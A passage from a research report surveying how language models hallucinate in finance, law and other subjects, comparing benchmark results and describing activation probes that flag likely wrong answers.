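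*Show Your Work* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of errors. It tested ten small open models on SEC filings and required each answer to come with a quotation from the filing. The models gave 944 confidently wrong answers:

| Error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Right digits, wrong scale or unit | 57 percent |
| Right row, wrong period or column | 30 percent |
| Wrong item | 13 percent |

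Software that checked the quotations could not detect the first two types, because the quoted line was genuine and contained the digits in the answer. Citing a source would therefore not have exposed 87 percent of these errors. On average, the models got 79 percent of current-period figures in the main financial statements right, but only 41 percent of figures in running text. These percentages come from small models and may not hold for larger ones.

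Wrong signs are harder to assess, and none of the studies described here gives a rate for them. Accountants often put negative numbers in parentheses, so (46) means a loss of 46. According to *ParseBench-2* (2026), software that converts documents into text can drop the parentheses or minus signs, or put the wrong year at the top of a column. If the parentheses are dropped and a model copies 46, its answer is a factual error but not an intrinsic hallucination, because it matches the text the model received.

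### Comparisons across companies and years

Analysts often need to compare several filings. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions, with the relevant passages supplied. A third of the questions concerned a single passage, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years. Three language models graded the answers. They marked an answer as partly correct if it was accurate but missed important information, so the share of correct answers understates how often the models avoided factual errors. The table therefore gives both the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that contained a factual error or contradiction.

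| | One passage: correct / wrong | Across companies: correct / wrong | Across years: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 / 15.4 | 43.6 / 28.6 | 43.5 / 23.7 |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 57.5 / 17.8 | 3.3 / 59.9 | 9.7 / 62.4 |
| Human experts | 92.4 / 0.7 | 82.7 / 2.5 | 85.9 / 1.6 |

GPT-5 gave about the same share of fully correct answers on all three tasks, but it made more factual errors when it had to combine passages. In one example from the study, a model found the right two percentages, 70 and 65, but assigned each to the wrong year. GPT-5 was also one of the graders, and a language model wrote the questions, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

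In practice, a system usually has to find the passages first. When Jiang and colleagues used retrieval for a sample of the questions, no model they tested got more than 27 percent right on any task. For comparisons between companies, the search found none of the relevant passages about three quarters of the time. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses a more specialised search and made about 26 errors on one set of questions about filings, compared with 68 to 82 for the alternatives.

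Asking a model the same question again may not reveal that it has misread a financial text. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about synthetic financial texts several times. In 99 percent of the hallucinated cases, all the answers appeared to have the same meaning, although the measure used to compare them may have missed differences in a single figure.

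Researchers or language models wrote the questions in all these tests. In law, Liu and colleagues also studied real filings in which people had relied on invented citations. The finance studies include no comparable collection of errors from investment reports or company accounts, so they provide little evidence of how often such errors reach readers.

### A growth rate from memory and from a table

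Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much Corrigan Freight's revenue grew in 2023. The company is invented, and its accounts contain these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,242 |
| Operating costs | 960 | 1,100 | 1,210 |

The correct answer is (1,242 − 1,150) / 1,150, or 8 percent. Without the table, the model must recall both revenue figures and calculate the growth rate, unless it remembers the rate itself. Shah and colleagues asked about revenue instead of financial ratios to avoid mixing recall with arithmetic.

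A small error in recall can cause a large error in the growth rate. If the model's figure for 2022 revenue is $1,080 million, it is only 6 percent off, which Shah and colleagues would have counted as correct. But the growth rate then comes out at 15 percent, almost double the true figure. The next table classifies this and other possible errors using the report's working definitions.

| Source | Error | Answer | Classification |
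|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recalls 2022 revenue as 1,080 | 15% | Extrinsic |
| Memory | Recalls both figures correctly but divides by 2023 revenue | 7.4% | Extrinsic, because the training data does not support the result |
| Memory | Uses a published 2022 figure of 1,130 that the company later corrected | 9.9% | Factual error, not a hallucination |
| Table | Calculates growth for 2022 | 15% | Intrinsic |
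| Table | Uses operating costs | 10% | Intrinsic |
| Table | Swaps 2022 and 2023 | −7.4% | Intrinsic |
| Table | Reads millions as thousands | 8% | The rate is correct, but any dollar amount would be an intrinsic error |
| Table | Conversion software swaps the two years before the model sees the table | −7.4% | Factual error, not a hallucination |

The answer of 15 percent appears twice, once from poor recall and once from reading the wrong columns. Scoring only the final answer would not distinguish these errors. The scale error doesn't affect the growth rate because it cancels out in the division, so a test of growth rates would not detect the most common error reported in *Show Your Work*.

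Researchers could separate recall from reading by asking a model for both revenue figures and the growth rate, first from memory and then with the table. If rarity causes the errors, supplying the table should help most with little-known companies. None of the finance studies described here makes this comparison with the same figures.

### Training on financial text

Training a model on more financial text to make up for thin coverage can increase errors in its summaries, as Li and Liu (2026) found in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks. They trained another version on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

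Each version then summarised 240 short texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Li and Liu looked for unsupported claims at three levels of detectability. The table gives the percentage of summaries their software flagged at each level.

| Level | Example | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
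| Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Covert-implicit: a claim that implies a quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 98 percent for overt hallucination in the last model, but its tables give 90.8 percent.

The clearest evidence comes from the 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in a summary had to be unsupported. The software flagged overt hallucinations in 0.8 percent of the original model's summaries, compared with 96.7 percent for the version trained on financial writing and 90.0 percent for the version with all three kinds of training. The difference also held for the 40 real excerpts in this group, where it flagged 1, 36 and 28 summaries respectively.

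The trained models often inserted the same amounts into unrelated summaries. One excerpt reported that a company's data center revenue had risen 142 percent. The original model repeated this figure, but the version trained on financial writing reported growth of 13 percent and revenue of "USD 1.3 billion", neither of which was in the excerpt. The phrase "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the version with all three kinds of training. Training seems to have taught the models to include the details a financial summary usually contains, even when the source lacks them.

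The sample of 240 texts is large enough to establish a difference of this size. A more serious limitation is that Li and Liu trained a single small model on a small amount of largely synthetic text. Uniform examples may have led it to memorise stock phrases, and a larger model, or one trained on more varied data, might behave differently.

The measured rates for the less obvious levels of hallucination are also less reliable. In a check against human judgments, the software missed about 47 percent of covert-explicit hallucinations and 46 percent of covert-implicit ones. The original model had the highest covert-implicit rate, which Li and Liu attribute to the software flagging faithful paraphrases. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their stated rule, which excludes claims whose key word appears in the source.

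Li and Liu also conclude that the calculation exercises made hallucination worse. The overall rates are consistent with this, but on texts without amounts, the model with those exercises had a slightly lower overt rate. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its overt rate was 64.6 percent. But that version often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented content. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises.

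The invented amounts are intrinsic hallucinations, so this study doesn't test whether more financial text improves recall. It shows that training on a subject's style and typical tasks can make a model less faithful to its sources. Other results for finance models are mixed. Kang and Liu found that FinMA-7B, which had extra training on financial tasks, explained obscure terms much less accurately than the general model it came from. Jiang and colleagues found that Fin-R1 scored best on single passages, but they did not test the general model it came from, so it is unclear how much its financial training contributed.

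Researchers could test the remedy better by training a model on many real filings. They could then measure recall by asking for revenue figures from those filings, and separately measure faithfulness by having the model summarise texts that contain no amounts. If the rarity explanation is right, recall should improve most for figures that were rare in the original training data, whether or not the summaries become more faithful.

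## Comparing subjects with sets of test questions

Models could do worse in law and finance because the subjects themselves are harder for them, or because the questions tend to concern rarer facts. We can't tell which from error rates by subject alone. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of questions about common facts wrong and 50 percent of questions about rare facts, whatever the subject. On a geography test where 80 percent of the questions concern common facts, its error rate is 18 percent. On a law test where only 20 percent do, its error rate is 42 percent. The error rate is more than twice as high in law, although the model is equally good at both subjects when the facts are equally common.

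Rarity is only one of the things that can differ between two sets of questions. At least five others can distort a comparison:

- **Difficulty:** the test writers may take textbook questions in one subject and specialist questions in another.
- **Precision:** a question about which federal appeals court decided a case has 13 possible answers, while a revenue figure may need four correct digits.
- **Grading:** Shah and colleagues accepted revenue figures within 10 percent of the truth, but a legal citation with the wrong page number is simply wrong.
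- **Change over time:** courts overrule decisions and companies correct their accounts, so an answer can be out of date without being invented.
- **Abstention:** a model that declines more often in one subject gives fewer wrong answers there, even if it knows no more.

### Six thousand questions in six domains

The broadest comparison of subjects comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 short questions in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. There is no separate domain for finance, and business is the closest. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case in the Arkansas Supreme Court. (The answer is Faulkner County.)

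Models answer closed-book, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can have a high rate while giving few wrong answers overall. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), or the accuracy in percent minus the index.

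The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8.

The most accurate models in the 2025 paper answered 39 percent of questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it, and scores from the two versions can't be compared. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures, and all numbers are percentages.

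| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | Original | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2 | 72.6 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79 | about 57 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | at most 77 | 4 | 1 to 4 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, although Fable 5.1 answered four times as many correctly. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions, while Haiku declined most of those it could not answer correctly. Fable 5.1 would look nearly three times worse than Haiku on hallucination rate alone.

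The board's text gives no accuracy for Gemini 4 Argon, but the three highest accuracy scores listed, 77 to 79 percent, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. Argon therefore answered at most 77 percent of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 4 percent. This means it gave wrong answers to at least about 1 percent of all the questions, and to 4 percent only if it got nothing right. Fable 5.2 answered 12 percent of the same questions wrongly. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest hallucination rate on the board, 8 percent, so a low rate is not evidence of knowledge.

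Two successive Google models show the difference between knowledge and restraint more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53 percent. It therefore answered about 40 percent of the questions wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an index of 33 and an accuracy of 55 percent on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board in early 2026, so it answered about 22 percent wrongly. Accuracy barely rose, but wrong answers fell by almost half. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 in July had an accuracy 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

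### Results by domain

No model led in every domain in the 2025 results. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, in software engineering, and in humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also ranked higher in some domains than they did overall. Grok 4 Fast, for example, was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

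These differences matter to someone choosing a model for legal work, but they don't show whether law is harder than health. Artificial Analysis publishes domain results on a scale that runs from the worst model to the best within each domain, so the best model in law would get the top colour even if every model did badly there.

Raw domain averages would not settle the question either. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the developers tested them on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. An average for law would therefore partly reflect how many easy legal questions this process removed. The developers also avoided questions about details of a particular source, such as page numbers, except in domains like law where knowing a specific section or provision is part of the subject, so models must be more precise in some domains than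 in others.

Grading differs as well. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but a section or version number must match exactly. The grading model's instructions also treat two similar financial answers differently. If a company earned "100 million", an answer of 100.2 million is correct, but if its profit was 28 million, an answer of 28.1 million is only partly correct because it gives more detail than the reference.

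Facts that change are a smaller problem here. The question writers favoured recent information, but fewer than 2 percent of the original questions depend on facts first published in 2025. Safety filters may be a bigger problem for some models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the requests passed on were scientific questions. Part of Fable 5's science score therefore measures Opus 4.8's knowledge, while its law score is probably affected less.

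### Long answers with sources

In a different test, models did better on law than on two other subjects. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation had three answers. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

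For each of the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions and sampled up to five claims per answer. Software looked up the cited source, checked whether it existed as cited, and read its text to see whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as hallucinated. In programming, a whole answer counted as hallucinated if it used a package, function or argument that does not exist. The table gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated, or of answers for programming.

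| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of any configuration. The averages combine shares of claims with shares of whole answers, so they are useful for ranking models but have no simple meaning as error rates. All these models date from 2025.

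In all 15 configurations without search, the rate was lower for law than for research or medicine. Many of the legal questions came from bar exams or resembled bar exam questions, which tend to test established rules. One asks whether a witness may repeat a mechanic's statement that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A model can answer with a well-known rule of evidence and choose a familiar authority to cite. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of subject from the effect of rarity, and the difference in rarity probably favours law.

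The checking was strict, but may not have been equally strict in every subject. A claim failed if the source supported only part of it, and a legal citation failed if any detail was wrong, including the year or the page reference. But claims whose sources the software could not open did not count as hallucinations. Subscription services hold many court opinions, so this rule could have lowered the measured hallucination rate for law. The software agreed with human annotators on 97.0 percent of judgments about whether a source existed and 87.9 percent about whether it supported the claim. That comparison used only ten answers, all about research, so the software's accuracy in law is less certain.

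Comparing programming languages holds the subject roughly constant. Fan and colleagues tested four languages, and most models made the fewest errors in Python, the most widely used. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7 percent of its answers about Python, 47.3 percent about R, 62.0 percent about Elixir and 63.3 percent about Scala. Opus 4.5 had rates between 20 and 30 percent in all four languages. The lower error rates in Python fit the rarity explanation, although nobody counted how often each function appeared in the training data, and the languages differ in other ways.

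### What web search removes

If missing knowledge caused most of the errors, search should remove most of them. In research and medicine, it did for Opus 4.5, reducing the hallucination rate by about two thirds, but it reduced GPT-5.2's rate by only about a third. In law, search reduced Opus 4.5's rate by about a quarter, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

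Fan and colleagues also give separate rates for the two checks, but only for the research questions. With search, citations that failed the first check fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent of claims for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2. Subtracting these shares from the overall hallucination rates leaves the claims that cited a real source that did not support them:

| Model | Real source, unsupported claim, without search | With search |
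|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.4 percent | 22.6 percent |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 47.2 percent | 46.2 percent |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement thus came from fewer false citations. It misdescribed real papers as often as before. The same pattern appeared in Verma's legal tests, where models often approved the wrong page of the right opinion.

Part of this leftover share may come from missing information rather than misreading. Models often could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they may have seen a paper's title and abstract but not the passage they needed. Fan and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the pattern without search, which is that titles appear on many web pages, while a paper's details appear only in its full text. Because search may not give the model the passage it needs, it is a weaker test of the rarity explanation than pasting the right document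 into the prompt.

The results for reasoning are harder to attribute to missing knowledge. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4 percent with reasoning turned off and 25.7 percent at the highest setting. Reasoning for longer gives a model no new facts about the law, so many of its errors without reasoning probably had some other cause. With reasoning, the model may have recalled the same facts more successfully, or replaced doubtful authorities with ones it knew better. More effort did not always help, since GPT-5.2's rate was higher at medium effort than at low effort, and Opus 4.5's rate was nearly the same at all three settings tested.

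Earlier mistakes also led to later ones. Depending on the model, between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the first answer about research reappeared in later answers. These references were already in the conversation, so repeating them doesn't have to reflect another gap in the model's knowledge.

### Invented items and obscure ones

To find out when models abstain, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science. In the arts and research, they used the same question templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents the invented *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*.

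The models usually abstained on the invented items but often gave wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears in the training data enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. This would also fit the finding by Lindsey and colleagues that a familiar name can suppress a refusal.

Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain much more often, especially on obscure items, but made the DeepSeek models abstain less often. Abstention therefore depends on the model as well as on the fact being asked about.

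Fan and colleagues saw no clear effect of subject in this experiment. Of the comparisons discussed here, this one comes closest to holding rarity equal, because the questions in all five subjects concerned very obscure or invented things. But it had only 50 questions per category and did not include law or finance. Rarity may also have differed between subjects, since a paper with 40 citations may appear in the training data far more often than a painting shown in a local gallery.

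### Tracing errors to the training data

A wrong answer to a test question doesn't show whether the right answer was in the model's training data. Ravichander and colleagues searched training data and sorted errors into three types: the correct fact was there (Type A), an incorrect or out-of-context version was there (Type B), or neither was (Type C). Their test has 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, and they collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models released in 2024 or earlier.

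On the tasks that called for an answer, GPT-4's hallucination rate ranged from 3 percent of the statements in its summaries to 86 percent on a group of yes-or-no questions with explanations. A model's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on another. A single hallucination rate for a model would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

Between 38 and 72 percent of the nonexistent packages, depending on the model, appeared somewhere in a training corpus. The researchers read examples and found that some names were private files within someone's project. Others were outdated packages, parts of a larger package, or code in another programming language. Missing data does not explain these Type B errors, since the name was in the training data but the model used it in the wrong setting. The samples were small, and the highest share, 72 percent, is 21 of 29 packages.

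Errors about imaginary meetings had a different origin. The researchers asked models to describe meetings between famous people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When a model invented a meeting, the two names seldom appeared together in any training document, so the model had probably not learned the story from a false source.

The 500 errors about US senators' universities, many of them Type A, are the strongest evidence against a simple version of the rarity explanation. But the form of the question could have caused many of these errors. The models first had to say whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the right answer was always no. A model that began with "yes" then had to name a senator to justify it. It might have named the right university if asked about that senator directly.

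The tracing has two further limits. Of the models traced, only OLMo has public training data, so the researchers used other public collections as stand-ins for the Llama and GPT training data. They also did not count how often each correct fact appeared, so some Type A errors may still have occurred because the correct fact was rare.

Summaries provide evidence that doesn't depend on training data. The researchers examined 100 unsupported statements from the models that summarised best and found that 83 misrepresented the article and 17 added outside information. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the additions. In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, additions were far more common than misrepresentations. The stronger models now add little, and most of their remaining errors in summaries are intrinsic. Such errors are rare in the best models, though, with GPT-4 at 3 percent.

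### Missing knowledge and other causes

Instead of tracing errors afterwards, a test can try to isolate each cause in advance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, sorted 9,448 items into four groups:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model lacks the information, for example because it is private, invented or too recent.
- **Wrong knowledge:** the model has learned something false or outdated, or confuses similar entities.
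- **Reasoning:** the facts are in the prompt, but the model must combine them correctly.
- **Instructions:** the model must obey limits on format, length or language.

They tested 24 models. The group for missing knowledge had the lowest error rate in 23 of them, and the group for reasoning had the highest in 23. These are the rates for three leading models, in percent:

| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
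|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 |

Missing knowledge may cause more hallucinations than its rate here suggests. Each group's rate depends on how hard Wu and colleagues made its questions, and the reasoning group includes mathematical olympiad problems. Many of the missing-knowledge questions are about things no model could know, and Fan and colleagues found that models are fairly good at declining to answer those. Obscure real facts are harder, but Wu and colleagues used obscure encyclopedia entries as a source for the wrong-knowledge group, so some errors caused by rarity are probably counted there instead.

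The instruction group also includes failures that this report does not count as hallucinations, such as using a comma when the prompt forbids commas. The four rates are best read as separate measures of a model's weaknesses. They do not measure what share of real-world hallucinations each cause produces.

A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that lack of data is not the only cause of errors about unknown things. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its error rate fell from 95.0 to 89.1 percent on mathematics, but rose from 12.0 to 29.6 percent on missing knowledge and from 43.2 to 67.0 percent on wrong knowledge. The coverage of those facts in its pretraining data had not changed. The extra training may have made the model forget facts, or made it more willing to answer without them.

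*PRISM* can't usefully compare subjects. Its wrong-knowledge group has one set of 40 questions that covers law, crime and the military together, and another of 33 on business. With 40 questions and an error rate of 20 percent, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

### Subjects at equal frequency

None of the studies discussed here compares law, finance and common knowledge using facts that appear equally often in the training data. It is therefore unclear whether the subjects differ only in how rare their facts are, or whether a legal fact is harder to learn than a geographical fact that appears just as often. Finance is the least well covered, since it has no domain of its own in *AA-Omniscience* and neither Fan and colleagues nor Ravichander and colleagues tested it as a subject.

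Researchers could test whether rarity explains the differences between subjects by using a model whose training data is public. They would choose facts from each subject that appear in the data about 10, 100 and 1,000 times, and check that the passages really contain them. They would ask every question twice, once allowing the model to abstain and once requiring an answer. If rarity is the explanation, the subjects should have about the same error rate at each frequency. If the model still made more errors on legal facts, one possible reason would be overshadowing by similar cases, which researchers could test by counting those cases as well.

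The questions would also need the same kind of answer, such as a year. Researchers could ask when a court decided a case, when a company first listed its shares and when a city was founded, and grade all three answers the same way. This would leave out court holdings, quotations and most financial figures, which by nature require precise answers, and there may be no equally exact questions about common knowledge to compare them with.

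## Reading hallucination from a model's internal activations

If the activations behind wrong answers differ consistently from those behind right ones, researchers can train a probe to detect the difference and flag likely errors without consulting an outside source. They can also use internal measurements to test whether errors of recall and misreadings of a supplied text produce different patterns.

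### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a law firm runs an open model on its own computers and wants a warning when the model is probably wrong about a court case. The firm could build a probe in five steps:

1. Ask the model several thousand questions and save the answers.
2. Compare each answer with the court record and label it right or wrong.
3. Run the model over each question and answer, and save its activations at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Averaging them over the tokens of the answer gives one list of 4,096 numbers, h.
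4. Find the weights w and the constant b that best separate wrong answers from right ones in the formula m = σ(w·h + b).
5. Test the probe on answers about cases that played no part in its training.

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results. After the constant is added, the function σ turns the total into m, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6, the total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and m would be about 0.62. The calculation does not change the language model itself.

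Most studies report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

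The last step matters because questions about the same document share names, numbers and vocabulary. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) trained probes on two sets of questions about company filings, one of which had 1,138 questions about only 278 documents. Splitting the questions at random put questions about the same document in both the training and test sets, which inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

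Wang also tried a probe on an untrained network with random weights, and the probe still scored 0.625. Such a network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can pick up surface features of the text that happen to correlate with errors. On this task, a probe's score therefore has to exceed about 0.63, not 0.5, to be evidence of anything the model learned. When Wang shuffled the labels, the score fell to about 0.5, as expected.

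A high score on unseen documents means that a weighted sum of activations can separate many wrong answers from right ones. It doesn't mean that the model uses this information to generate its answers, or that it "knows" when it is wrong. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change, as Ferrando and colleagues did with features for known and unknown entities.

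### Invented names and dates in long answers

Most early probes judged short answers as a whole. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score a long answer token by token as the model writes it. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated some on three other open models.

To get labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for the people, organisations, dates, citations and other entities in each answer. It marked each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and they counted the last two as hallucinated. They gave every token the label of its entity. An entity's score was the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

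The labels contain errors. A human who checked the labels for 50 entities agreed with 84 percent of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling caught 81 percent of these but wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unaltered entities. Because the labelling checks entities against the web, the labels strictly speaking mark factual errors.

The main rival method was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. With p(c) for the share of answers in group c, the score is:

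semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the score is 0. If seven give one date and three give another, it is 0.61. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, so differences in wording don't raise the score. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity and had the model continue it ten times. The table gives the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.3 70B.

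| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on general topics (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The adapters in the last column are small sets of weights added to the language model during training. They make errors easier to detect but can also change how the model behaves. In the 8B model, adapters trained without any safeguard lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 70.9 to 63.4 percent. Adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions restored the score and barely weakened detection. The linear probe provides better evidence about the original model because it does not change the activations.

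The linear probe did not always lead. In the 8B model, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions did better on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy did slightly better on mathematics. The trivia scores are probably too high for every method, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

Obeso and colleagues did not train any probe on mathematics or HealthBench, so those results show some transfer to new tasks. They suggest that the probe's scores on mathematics reflect correctness more broadly, not just whether a name is invented. But each solution received the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. If the model writes more on problems it gets wrong, length could account for part of the result.

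Probes trained on long answers transferred to short ones better than the reverse. Those trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on short answers when both judged short answers. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones. Much of the earlier work used short trivia questions, so its scores may not carry over to the paragraphs a chatbot usually writes.

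Probes also detected hallucinations in text written by other models. When one model's answers were fed into a second model, the second model's probe typically had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own answers. Probes in larger models did better on text from all the models, and errors by smaller models were easier for every probe to detect. The second model's probe can't be detecting the first model's internal uncertainty, since it has no access to that model's activations. It may rely on facts the second model has learned, or on features common in invented text, such as very specific details.

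Asking the models whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89, but less well on long answers, where they ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. The models' written judgments of their own answers therefore contain only part of the information that the probe extracts.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. On general topics, the best probe for the 70B model caught 72 percent of hallucinated entities at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 entities in a set of answers are hallucinated. The probe would catch about 36 of them and wrongly flag 95 correct ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. If 200 were hallucinated, it would catch about 144 and wrongly flag 80, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be right.

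Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make models abstain. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1 percent of the questions and got 27.9 percent of those right. When software stopped the answer at any token with a probe score above 0.5, the model attempted 19.1 percent and got 50.4 percent of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 percent, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10 percent. The researchers consider this trade-off impractical for real use.

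### Confident errors with the filing supplied

Wang's study tests probes on errors that poor recall cannot directly explain. Three open models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, had to calculate a figure, such as a growth rate, from an excerpt of a company filing that included a table. The questions came from the FinQA and TAT-QA datasets. An answer counted as right if it was within 2 percent of the correct figure, ignoring differences of scale such as thousands versus millions.

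Wang focused mainly on answers that look reliable. Each model answered a question once, then eight more times with some randomness. Wang called the first answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Wang compared the probe with signals that take little compute to get from a model's output, such as the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and the model's response when asked whether its answer was true. These are the results on FinQA, where the last three columns give AUROC among confident answers only.

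| Model | Confident answers | Wrong, of confident answers | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 23% | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
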